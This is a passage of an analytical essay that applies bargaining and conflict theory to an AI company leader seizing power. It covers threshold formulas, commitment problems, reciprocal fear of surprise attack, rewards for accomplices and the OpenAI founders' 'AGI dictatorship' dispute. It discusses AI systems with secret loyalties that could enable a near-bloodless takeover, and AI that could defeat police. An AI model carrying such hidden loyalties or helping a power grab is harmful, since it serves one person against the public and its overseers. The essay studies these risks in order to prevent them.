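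In a seizure of power, A is the company leader and B is everyone who would lose, including the state, rival companies and the public. The threshold formula gives the same lower limit as Fearon's model on what the leader would accept instead of trying. Success is worth 1 − a to the leader, failure −a and not trying x. An attempt is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of success, p, is above x + a, which means x must be below p − a. Fearon's model also includes B, who can change x.

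Suppose the leader has a 30% chance of success and an attempt would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of the prize. Both sides would then prefer a bargain that gives the leader between 20% and 40% to an attempt. A leader who expects to get only 1% lawfully would rather make an attempt, and everyone else would gain by raising the offer to 25%. This is an ugly conclusion because the bargain rewards someone for being dangerous. Making the leader less dangerous may require giving up much less. If better security cut the chance of success to 5%, the leader would expect to lose by making an attempt, and nobody would have to offer the leader anything.

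The bargain would also be hard to negotiate. A government, several companies and millions of citizens would have to agree on who would make the concessions. A leader who openly asked for a quarter of the future in return for not staging a coup would probably be arrested. Any real bargain would therefore have to be mostly unspoken, with the leader receiving generous contracts and political access in return for good behaviour.

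### What a larger prize does

The table shows the bargaining range when the leader has a 30% chance of success and each side loses 10 units by fighting, however large the prize is.

| Value of the prize | Leader's share that both sides prefer to fighting | Total saved by not fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.299 to 0.301 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.29999 to 0.30001 | 20 |

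The range of bargains that everyone would prefer to a seizure narrows but never disappears. A larger prize increases both what the leader could win by seizing power and what everyone else can offer in a bargain, so the size of the prize can't explain a seizure by itself.

A larger prize makes mistakes about the chance of success more dangerous. Suppose the leader thinks a power grab has a 31% chance of success, everyone else thinks it has a 30% chance, and each side would lose 10 units of value in the fight, whatever the size of the prize. If the prize is worth 100 units, the leader will settle for 21% of it and the others will give up to 40%, so the disagreement hardly matters. If the prize is worth 10,000, the leader wants at least 30.9% and the others will give at most 30.1%, so no offer is acceptable to both.

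The losses from fighting may not be fixed, though. If a fight would destroy a tenth of the future's value, the loss grows with the prize, and the range of bargains both sides would prefer to fighting stays wide. Prison does the leader the same harm however large the prize, but a war fought with advanced weapons could destroy much of what everyone was fighting over.

Risk aversion also widens the range. Suppose both sides' utility is the square root of their share and fighting destroys nothing. The leader's 30% chance of winning everything has a utility of 0.3, the same as a guaranteed 9%. The other side's 70% chance is worth a guaranteed 49%, so both sides prefer any deal that gives the leader between 9% and 51% to fighting, whatever the size of the prize. Even if the leader's utility were linear, the range would run from 30% to 51%, because the others would give up a lot to avoid the risk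 of losing everything.

Fearon accepts that a leader who enjoys risk might reject every reasonable offer. He compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many heads of state have been like that, though Hitler may have been.

### Secrets about AI capabilities

If both people in Fearon's $100 example were sure of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no split of the $100 could give them both that much. Rational people with the same information should not disagree like this, but each may know things the other doesn't.

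Fearon's main historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. They couldn't simply tell the Russians this, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

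An AI company's leader could have the same difficulty. Suppose the future is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 in an attempt to seize power. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that the company's best AI is ordinary, in which case an attempt would have a 5% chance of success. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is far ahead of all others, in which case the chance of success would be 60%.

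A leader with an ordinary AI wouldn't try to seize power even without an offer, because 5 − 10 is negative. A leader with the better AI would want at least 50. If the government offers 50, it prevents an attempt and keeps the other 50. If it offers nothing, it keeps 100 when the leader has the ordinary AI and gets an average of 40 − 10 = 30 when the leader has the better one. With a 20% chance of the better AI, the overall average is 86, so the government does better by offering nothing and risking an attempt. Offering 50 would be better only if the government thought the chance of the better AI was above 71%.

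The leader with the better AI would like to correct the government's estimate, but a leader with an ordinary AI would gain by falsely claiming to have the better one. Fearon proves that, in a simple game of this kind, announcements that require no sacrifice leave the risk of war unchanged. A demonstration would be more convincing, but showing that the AI could break into military networks would also show the military what to repair.

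A government might also refuse a deal it would otherwise accept, to discourage others from making threats. Fearon notes that some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. With several AI companies at the frontier, a payment to one leader could lead the others to expect payment if they became dangerous too.

But secrecy can't explain every failure to agree. In Fearon's basic model, once both sides know the facts, conceding is always better than fighting. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this gives an odd account of the approach to the Second World War. By 1939, British leaders understood Hitler's aims much better than before, and what they learned made them less willing to satisfy him. If private information about military strength often caused wars, there should be many cases in which a government lowered its estimate of its own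 strength because an opponent refused to back down, but Fearon himself knew of no clear case.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

A deal can also fail even when both sides know everything, because one of them will later gain by breaking it. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon argues that a declining country may attack because it dislikes the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later.

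Powell gives a simple condition for when this happens. Let d be the fraction of the prize's value that fighting destroys, and let D be how much one side's chance of winning is about to fall. If the sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight now when

D(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the declining side gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is what fighting destroys.

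Suppose AI progress is so fast that a company with a one-year lead is briefly much stronger than everyone else. Its leader has a 40% chance of seizing control today. In a year, rivals and the government will have similar systems, and the chance will be 5%. An attempt would destroy 20% of the future's value, so trying now is worth 0.4 × 0.8, or 32% of the future, to the leader. After a year, the others would have a 95% chance of winning a fight, so they would accept no less than 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. The leader could then keep at most 24%, so trying now is better. Equivalently, the 35-point drop in the leader's chance of winning is worth 0.35 × 0.8, or 28% of the future, which is more than the 20% an attempt would destroy.

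If they fought today, the leader could expect 32% and the others 48%, so both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave the leader 35% and the others 65%. But in a year, the leader could expect only 4% from fighting and would have to accept almost any cut to its share. The leader can foresee this, so the promise of 35% is worth little.

Dividing d by 1 − d gives the fall in the chance of success above which peace fails.

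| Share of value that fighting destroys | Fall in the chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 percentage point |
| 5% | 5.3 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 50% | None is large enough |

Only an enormous shift in power would make a destructive seizure worthwhile, but a very small shift could be enough if the seizure were nearly bloodless. If secretly loyal AI systems let someone take over a government with little damage, even a slightly shrinking lead could make peace fail.

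Slower change makes a peaceful arrangement easier to reach, but less so for people who care about the distant future. Suppose the leader's chance of success fell from 40% to 5% over 35 years, by one percentage point a year. If both sides discount the future by 5% a year, a peaceful arrangement exists, because the others can give the leader especially good terms in the early years. If they discount it by only 0.1% a year, those early years make up very little of the future's total value. Even if the leader had everything for 35 years and 24% from then on, that would be worth about 27% of the whole future, less than the 32% from an immediate attempt.

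Powell finds the same mechanism in other researchers' models of coups and civil wars, so it isn't limited to conflict between countries. If the company is gaining strength instead of losing it, the mechanism gives the government a reason to break up the company or take it over early. Fear that the other side will move first is another danger, even when neither side is in decline.

The historical evidence is mixed. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk a large war partly because they worried about Russia's growing army. But they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so Fearon doubts that fear of decline alone caused the war.

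Another objection, from the political scientists Leventoğlu and Slantchev, is that the usual accounts of commitment problems don't explain how fighting could solve one unless it completely destroyed one side, and very few wars end that way. This objection applies less to a seizure that brings lasting control of the whole world, since no rival would be left to bargain with, but it applies fully to someone who seizes one company or country and still faces powerful rivals.

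### Bargaining over the sources of power

A company and a government might bargain over computer chips, access to the best models or control of military systems, all of which make their owner stronger in the next round of bargaining. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that even when concessions strengthen the other side in this way, fighting at once is often no better than giving something up.

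His model has two states that divide territory year after year. Each year, one makes a demand, and the other accepts it or fights. The more territory a state holds, the better its chances in a war. If those chances change smoothly with territory, the states never fight, because each demand is just small enough that the other state would rather accept it than fight.

But a peaceful bargain can still leave one side with nothing. In the simplest version of the model, each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Suppose a war would cost the weaker bargainer as much as two years' control of all the territory, and both sides discount the future by 10% a year. The stronger bargainer can then take an extra 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2%, of the territory each year. Starting from an equal split, it owns everything after 25 years, though the weaker bargainer would not have done better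 by fighting at any point.

A company might gain control of a government's computing, then its communications, then its weapons, through bargaining that was rational at every step but led to the same result as a coup.

If a little more territory makes victory much more likely, the side that starts out stronger gradually takes nearly everything. If it makes victory only slightly more likely, the two sides move towards a stable and roughly equal division. Nobody knows which case fits AI. Exclusive access to AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, but if rivals can easily copy the leader's methods, the balance may stay fairly even.

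Fighting becomes possible when a small concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in power. Powell calculates that the jump must be fairly large. If fighting destroys 20% of the value, a side would have to lose 25 percentage points of its chance of winning before war was certain. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in 1939, partly because Finnish leaders expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Both countries had wanted to avoid the war that followed. Similarly, a government might make many concessions to an AI company but refuse to let it run the systems that launch missiles.

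The stronger side can sometimes keep the peace by giving up some of what makes it strong. A company that feared a government crackdown could share its best models with rivals or let the government control some of its chips. Fearon notes that European powers similarly used to let their rivals gain territory as compensation for their own gains. This approach works only if the stronger side can't easily take back what it gave up.

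### A long future can make fighting more attractive

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that a long future can discourage cooperation. People often expect it to encourage cooperation, because both sides in a feud would lose many years of peaceful gains. But winning today may make one side stronger tomorrow, and that advantage can keep growing. A side that settles shares what is available now and also gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

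Imagine two sides that share 100 units a year. Each must spend 20 a year on arms to stop the other from taking its half, so peace gives each side 30 a year. A year-long fight would destroy 60 of that year's 100 units, and each side would still spend 20 on arms. With even chances of winning, each side's expected return in the first year is 0.5 × 40 − 20 = 0. The winner would then get all 100 units a year and need no arms, so each side's expected return would be 50 a year from then on.

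| Years that the sides care about | Value of peace to each side | Value of fighting to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 300 | 450 |

Someone who expects AI to extend their life by centuries, or who cares about distant generations, would be far beyond the third row. Lock-in makes the problem worse, because it would let the winner keep the gains indefinitely.

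Some evidence suggests that leaders think about the cost of guarding against an enemy forever. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States never launched that war, although the Cold War lasted for decades.

Both sides would do better to disarm together than to make either choice in the table, because each would get 50 a year from the start, without the destruction. They arm only because neither can trust the other to stay disarmed, so the underlying problem is again the lack of a reliable promise.

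### Can the sides divide control?

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but Fearon thinks this would have broken too many customs to work. He doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because people can usually add money or concessions on other issues. They can also draw lots for a prize, as Mafia bosses have reportedly done with construction contracts to avoid a war between families.

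Powell argues that a bargain is possible even when the prize can't be divided. If a leader has a 30% chance of winning a fight that would destroy 20% of the prize, fighting is worth 24% of the prize to the leader and 56% to the other side. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 30% and 70%, because it destroys nothing. But the lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. Someone who lost a lottery for control of the world, and still had the means to seize it, would have strong reason to ignore the result.

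Institutions offer a better way to share control than a lottery. One group could control the training of an AI system, another the chips it runs on, and a third its military uses, with each able to stop the others. Leaders could also serve limited terms or need a large majority for irreversible decisions. These arrangements would give each side part of what it wants from control, but they could not satisfy a side that wants to outrank everyone else.

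A division of control like this lasts only if people can enforce it. A veto over military AI is worthless if the machines obey someone who ignores the veto. An independent board may restrain a chief executive while the company depends on its staff, but may lose that power once AI does the staff's work. Dividing control can make a bargain possible, but it doesn't remove the commitment problem.

### Agreements that AI enforces

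Advanced AI might be able to enforce promises that people can't. In the earlier example, a reliable guarantee of 35% of the future would have persuaded the leader not to try to seize power. If both sides built AI systems to protect that share, and neither could later change the systems' instructions, the agreement could survive even after one side became much stronger.

Using an AI to enforce the bargain would be difficult to arrange. Both sides would need to be sure that the AI had no secret loyalty, which is hard to check, especially if one of them built it. The AI would need enough power to overrule either side, so whoever corrupted it would gain control of the long-term future. It would also have to be ready before the balance of power shifted, when the technology might still be too immature to trust. And a perfectly enforced agreement could bind later generations to terms they had no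 part in choosing.

AI could also help the parties bargain without giving up their secrets. An AI inspector might examine a company's most advanced system, report only whether the system exceeded an agreed limit, and delete everything else it had learned. The company could prove its strength without revealing its methods. However, a government that received such proof might immediately shut the company down.

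Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are optimistic that countries could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that arms-control inspections have worked well under those conditions. A planned seizure inside a company would be much harder to detect, because a secretly loyal AI could do the same work as an honest one, in the same data centre, until its owner needed it for the seizure.

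### Bargains inside a state

People inside a country usually have a police force above them to make them keep their promises, while countries do not. Skaperdas (2008) argues in *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars* that civil conflict makes economic sense only where people can't write complete and enforceable contracts. In a country with working courts, a company leader can rely on keeping their shares without an army to protect them, even if the company has lost its lead. This makes the lawful alternative more valuable, and a seizure less tempting, than a similar calculation about war between countries would suggest.

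But courts can't enforce every bargain. No judge would uphold a contract that paid someone not to overthrow the government. The government can also change the rules by raising taxes on AI profits or taking over the company, and the company's leader may have little legal protection if the public supports the change. A leader who expects this may believe that a later government will break a promise of ownership over a large part of the future.

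Courts depend on police and soldiers to carry out their orders. Someone whose AI could defeat those forces would no longer need to keep an agreement, so other people would have no reason to trust an agreement with them. A contest that began under the law would then resemble a conflict between countries, with each side relying on its own strength.

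## Does fear of a rival's seizure make an attempt rational?

A leader who expects a rival to seize power has less to lose by trying first, because the rival may soon take everything anyway. Let q be the chance that a rival will seize control if the leader does nothing, and suppose the leader thinks living under that rival would be as bad as a failed attempt. With failure at 0 and an undisturbed future at 100, the value of not trying is

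S = (1 − q) × 100

The table gives the threshold for an ambitious leader, who values sole control at 300, and for a reluctant one, who values it at 80 and would turn it down in safer times.

| Chance that a rival seizes control (q) | Value of not trying (S) | Threshold, ambitious leader | Threshold, reluctant leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 33% | None is high enough |
| 20% | 80 | 27% | 100% |
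| 50% | 50 | 17% | 63% |
| 90% | 10 | 3% | 13% |

So an attempt can have the higher expected value even for someone with no ambition to rule, provided they are frightened enough.

The thresholds fall this fast because the rival is assumed to take exactly what the leader would lose by failing. That assumption fits a leader who fears for their own freedom or fortune better than one who fears for the world, because a failed attempt may leave the rival as dangerous as before. Suppose the rival's rule would leave the ambitious leader 100 worse off, even if the leader were already in prison. At q = 50%, not trying is worth 50 and failing is worth −50, so the threshold is 100 / 350, or 29%. At q = 90% it is still 26%.

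### Two leaders who would both rather wait

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

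Suppose two AI company leaders each value the present arrangement at 100, sole control at 120 and ruin at 0. A surprise attempt to seize control has an 80% chance of success, so its expected value is 96. A leader caught by surprise has a 20% chance of keeping what they have, which is worth 20. If both try at once, each has a 45% chance of winning, which is worth 54.

| | The rival holds back | The rival tries |
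|---|---|---|
| **The leader holds back** | 100 | 20 |
| **The leader tries** | 96 | 54 |

A leader who is sure what the rival will do should do the same. But a small doubt that the rival will hold back is enough to make trying the better choice. If the leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival will try, holding back is worth 84 on average and trying is worth 87.6. The two options are worth the same when that chance is about 10.5%. Two people who barely want to rule could therefore both make an attempt, and get 54 each instead of 100, because each was only 89% sure that the other would hold back.

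The fear can also grow without any new evidence. Suppose 5% of leaders are ambitious enough to try whatever happens. Another 10% are nervous and will try if they see at least a 5% chance that the other leader will. The remaining 85% have the payoffs in the table, so they will try if that chance is above 10.5%. If everyone knows these proportions, the nervous leaders try because of the ambitious ones. That raises the chance of an attempt to 15%, so everyone else tries as well. If only 5% of leaders were nervous, the chance would stop at 10% and the rest would hold back.

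This happens only if striking first is a large advantage. If better security cut the chance that a surprise attempt succeeds from 80% to 40%, a leader who held back would have a 60% chance of surviving one, for an expected value of 60. Trying would have an expected value of at most 0.4 × 120, or 48, so even a leader certain that the rival would try should hold back and rely on the defences.

### Preemptive and preventive attempts

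An attempt is preemptive if the leader thinks a rival is about to seize control. It is preventive if the leader thinks the rival isn't about to act but is becoming strong enough to seize control later. Powell's condition describes this second fear.

A preventive attempt is harder to justify because there is still time to do something else. Suppose the ambitious leader sees a 10% chance each year that a rival will seize control. Over five years that adds up to 41%, which lowers the threshold from 33% to 20%. But the leader could instead wait a year, accepting a 10% risk, and use the time to improve security or warn the government. The rival may also falter during that year. The five-year figure applies only if the leader could do nothing useful in the meantime and this is the last good chance to act.

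Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied the same temptation in countries that fear each other's AI. They considered three ways this fear could lead to war and judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a country was more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If company leaders are similar, the most worrying leader is the one who is ahead and sees the others catching up, rather than the one who is behind.

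In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the rival's AI programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to start a war over, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

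Some of these reasons are weaker for companies. The people who run them don't think advanced AI is science fiction, and no nuclear arsenal protects one company from another. But the uncertainty about a rival's progress applies just as much to companies. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides can reach different conclusions about which is stronger. They also think fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified. A company leader who knows of a rival's unreleased model only through rumours could act on a similarly unjustified fear.

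The three risks in the paper's title are being overtaken by a rival, starting a war and losing control of the AI. Losing control is a particular problem for someone acting out of fear, because fear makes people hurry. Suppose q = 50% has lowered the ambitious leader's threshold to 17%. A careful attempt might have a 30% chance of success, but a rushed one might depend on AI that nobody has tested properly. If there is only a 50% chance that the AI obeys, the overall chance falls to 15%, which is below the threshold, so the leader should not try.

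Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous, because a country that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should expect its rivals to be just as alarmed. Likewise, a leader who thinks whoever moves first will rule the world gives every rival a reason to move first.

### "AGI dictatorship"

The best-documented example of this fear among AI leaders comes from OpenAI's early years. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They and others founded OpenAI later that year. In a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote that it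 would be very bad news if Google's AI lab DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

By 2017, the founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars and therefore a for-profit company. Musk asked for majority ownership and the job of chief executive. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with him, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He proposed a board that would probably grow to 16 people, on which he would have 25% of the influence.

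Two of his co-founders, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and the engineer Greg Brockman, came close to accepting. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had changed their minds. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him, and they feared he would keep that control.

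They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They shared that fear, and for the same reason they objected to an arrangement under which Musk himself "could become a dictator". They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why he cared so much about the title of chief executive and how AGI was connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over.

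These people had founded a company because they feared one possible dictator, and they now feared that the company could produce another. Musk left in February 2018, saying that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Each new company was meant to make someone else less likely to control AGI, but it also gave the people running the existing ones another rival to fear.

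The emails show that fear shaped a struggle over control of a company. They don't show that anyone planned to seize power over a state or the world, or suggest that Hassabis wanted to be a dictator. They also show that people can fear a rival and still limit what they would risk to win. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that they were not willing to destroy the world in a close race, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

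OpenAI published the whole September exchange, but it chose which other messages to include, and it had an interest in making Musk look eager for control. Musk was suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

### What the trial added

Musk and Altman have both said they didn't want any one person to control AGI, and each side accused the other of seeking that control, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk testified that he wanted a counterweight to Google, which had all the money, computers and talent. Brockman recalled Musk saying that people needed to know he was in charge.

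Altman told the jury about a "hair-raising" moment when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died, and Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". According to evidence at the same trial, OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023 partly because he resisted its oversight, and Sutskever had accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied being dishonest and returned to his job within days.

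The court never decided whose story was right. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). According to The Decoder (2026), the jury answered only questions about the time limit. Musk announced that he would appeal. The testimony about his wish for control comes mostly from people he was suing, though the 2017 emails support much of it.

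### Why it is hard to reassure a rival

Altman also testified that Musk had said he wanted control only in the company's early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If the two leaders in the earlier game could make each other such a promise and believe it, neither would have a reason to try to seize power.

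*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make a believable promise of this kind to other countries, showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". Accepting such limits has some precedent. At points during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

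One difficulty, known as the commitment problem, is that a promise not to seize power has to hold after the person who made it has become much more powerful. Suppose a company leader agrees to forfeit something worth 50 if they ever seize power. This would deter a leader who was unlikely to succeed. But if AI later made success almost certain, the leader could take control worth 300 in place of a future worth 100, and would still be about 150 better off after the penalty. A leader who planned to seize power all along would happily accept the penalty and wait.

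People also change, or other people replace them. Even if Musk sincerely meant to give up control in 2017, his co-founders had to guess what he would want once the company was close to AGI. Patell and Guest note that nobody in government has ever had as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would bring, so an adversary may assume the worst about how officials would use it.

For these reasons, they also consider measures that would make trampling difficult or impossible, rather than just discourage it. These include training AI systems to follow rules that respect other countries' sovereignty, and building hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities. A company could do something similar by training its AI to refuse to help anyone seize power and letting outsiders check this, though rivals would have to trust the check.

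Reassurance is easier when the rival is unsure of the danger. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will make a seizure possible, a 50% chance that this leader will be the one who gets such AI, and a 50% chance that the leader would then use it. The rival should expect an attempt with a probability of 12.5%, just above the 10.5% at which leaders in the game start to attempt a seizure themselves. If the leader can persuade the rival that the chance of using the AI is only 20%, the total falls to 5% and the rival can wait. The assurance may not have to last forever, since the rival might catch up.

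### Could warnings start a scramble?

80,000 Hours warns that efforts to prevent extreme concentration of power could trigger a scramble for it. If everyone believes everyone else is trying to consolidate power, more people may try to seize it first. Publicity could also lead ambitious people to consider seizing power.

In the earlier game, a warning that raised each leader's suspicion from 5% to 15% would make both try to seize power, even if neither had wanted to before. But the same warning might lead companies and governments to improve their security, and if that cut the chance of a successful surprise attempt to 40%, neither leader would have a reason to try. Staying silent is also risky, because people who have never heard of the danger won't build defences against it.

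It therefore matters which information people publish. 80,000 Hours suggests using less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". It also favours work that a would-be usurper couldn't easily misuse, such as checking AI systems for hidden loyalties, over detailed accounts of how someone might take over. Even good defences can shift the danger. Stronger government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but could make it easier for government officials to do so.

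This is all speculative, and nobody has seen such a scramble, though OpenAI's early history is at least a mild version of one. Talk of someone else using AGI to become a dictator made its founders more determined to compete and more suspicious of one another.

### Cheaper ways to stop a rival

Fear of a rival lowers S only if the leader has no better way to deal with the rival. Suppose q is 50%, and the leader has a 20% chance of seizing control worth 300. The attempt looks better than doing nothing, because it is worth 60 and doing nothing is worth 50. But suppose exposing the rival's plans would cut q to 15%, at a cost to the leader of 5. Exposure would be worth 85 − 5 = 80, and the threshold would rise from 17% to 27%. The attempt is the best choice only if every lawful option would leave the rival with more than a 40% chance of seizing control.

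A leader with a real chance of taking over a country very likely has lawful ways to hinder a rival's attempt. Such a leader presumably has lawyers, money, access to officials and some of the best AI in the world, and could find plenty of allies among the many people who would lose if the rival succeeded.

A leader who has strong evidence against the rival can show it to the government, the press or the rival's own employees. If the evidence is too weak to persuade any of them, the leader should ask why it justifies a q of 50%.

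A leader might have strong evidence and still be unable to use it. The rival might already control the officials who would investigate. The rival's AI might have a secret loyalty that only the leader's own systems can detect, and nobody else would have much reason to trust those systems. Or the rival might be hours away from acting. A preemptive attempt makes most sense in cases like these, but they are easy to imagine and hard to confirm.

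Lawsuits are a slow and uncertain remedy. Musk lost his case because of a deadline. A judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers to obtain trade secrets, and xAI asked an appeals court to revive it in August 2026 (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026). Neither case was about stopping a coup, so they are little guide to how courts would handle one. But Musk kept his companies after losing in court, while people who fail to overthrow a government usually fare much worse.

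### Is the fear sincere?

Someone who wants power for its own sake has good reason to warn of a dangerous rival. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the judge remarked that Musk, despite his stated fears about AI, was creating a company "in the exact same space", as Jamaica Gleaner reported. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) called the lawsuit part of a campaign to slow OpenAI down for xAI's benefit. Musk similarly accused OpenAI's leaders of using a charitable mission to enrich themselves. A person can also sincerely fear a rival and want to rule, and may not know which motive is stronger.

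One way to tell them apart is to offer a limit that would bind both sides. The reluctant leaders in the earlier game would accept an enforceable ban on seizing power, because it would guarantee each of them 100, while even a surprise attempt is worth only 96. A leader who valued sole control at 300 and had the same 80% chance would refuse, because an attempt would be worth 240. Sutskever and Brockman proposed something like this in 2017, when they told Musk they could create another structure in which nobody could become a dictator.

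If Altman's account is right, Musk's refusal to limit his control in writing is what one would expect from someone who wanted to keep it. But OpenAI also reports that Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it. A leader who fears a rival might refuse a limit for much the same reason, if they doubted that anyone would enforce it on the rival.

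## Can the prize be divided among those who help?

Until AI can do everything a seizure of power requires, the leader will need accomplices, and each of them will have to decide whether helping is worth the risk. An engineer who secretly made a company's AI loyal to its chief executive, for example, could go to prison. The reward would have to be large enough to justify that risk, and the engineer would have to believe that the chief executive would deliver it.

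### What an accomplice stands to gain

In *The paradox of revolution*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1971) asked why anyone joins a revolution. Everyone lives under the new government whether or not they fought for it, and one more fighter hardly changes the result. But if the revolution fails, the old government punishes the people who took part. Tullock concluded that people join for private rewards, such as a post in the new government, and that the public benefits hardly affect their decision.

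Let R be the value of an accomplice's private reward if the attempt succeeds, P the harm from punishment if it fails, and p the chance of success. Let V be how much the accomplice values the change of ruler itself, and c how much their help raises the chance of success. Joining is better than staying out when

pR − (1 − p)P + cV > 0

Suppose a takeover has a 30% chance of success, and a helper values the reward for success at 300 and the punishment for failure at −60. The helper's private expected gain is 90 − 42 = 48. One helper among a thousand might raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Even if that helper thought the new ruler would be a disaster worth −1,000, their added contribution would subtract only 1 from the total, so joining would still look worthwhile.

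If a small conspiracy needs three people and fails if any one of them refuses, however, each raises the chance of success from zero to 30% by joining. The same disapproval then subtracts 300, and the helper refuses. So if AI lets a leader manage with three accomplices instead of a thousand, the leader has fewer people to persuade, but each person's opinion of the plan has much more effect on whether they join.

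Apolte (2015) writes in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* that Tullock thought dictators have little to fear from the public and a lot to fear from senior officials, who can change the outcome and can expect high office if they win. In *Revolutions and rational choice*, Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024) discuss a gap in this kind of explanation, which is that somebody has to organise the group that hands out the rewards, and the first organisers bear most of the risk. An AI company already has staff, money and a chain of command, so its leader could avoid much of this difficulty.

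People also help for reasons other than private reward. Courtois and colleagues point out that Lenin told young workers in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, which triumphed that October. A leader might likewise recruit people who believe in the cause and ask for nothing, though they may turn against a leader who abandons it.

### Large promises cost the leader little

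If accomplices' preferences are satiable or nearly so, a leader can offer them fortunes while giving up very little of a vast prize. Suppose the future is worth $10²¹, as in the earlier example of a leader with a 1% lawful share. Promising $1 quadrillion to each of ten accomplices would give away only 0.001% of that value.

An accomplice with logarithmic utility might have $1 million today and be left with $1,000 after a failed attempt. If utility is measured by the number of zeros in each fortune, staying out is worth 6, failure 3 and the promised reward 15, so the accomplice's threshold is (6 − 3) / (15 − 3), or 25%. But many employees of AI companies own shares. If the accomplice expected such shares to be worth $1 billion one day, staying out would be worth 9 and the threshold would rise to 50%.

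The leader would have to give up 1% of the future to make the promise a thousand times larger, and this would lower the original threshold only from 25% to 20%. People with nearly satiable wants need little to be happy, so it is hard to tempt them into an attempt that will probably fail. An accomplice with linear preferences would accept a much lower chance of success for the same promise, but would also have a reason to take the leader's share afterwards.

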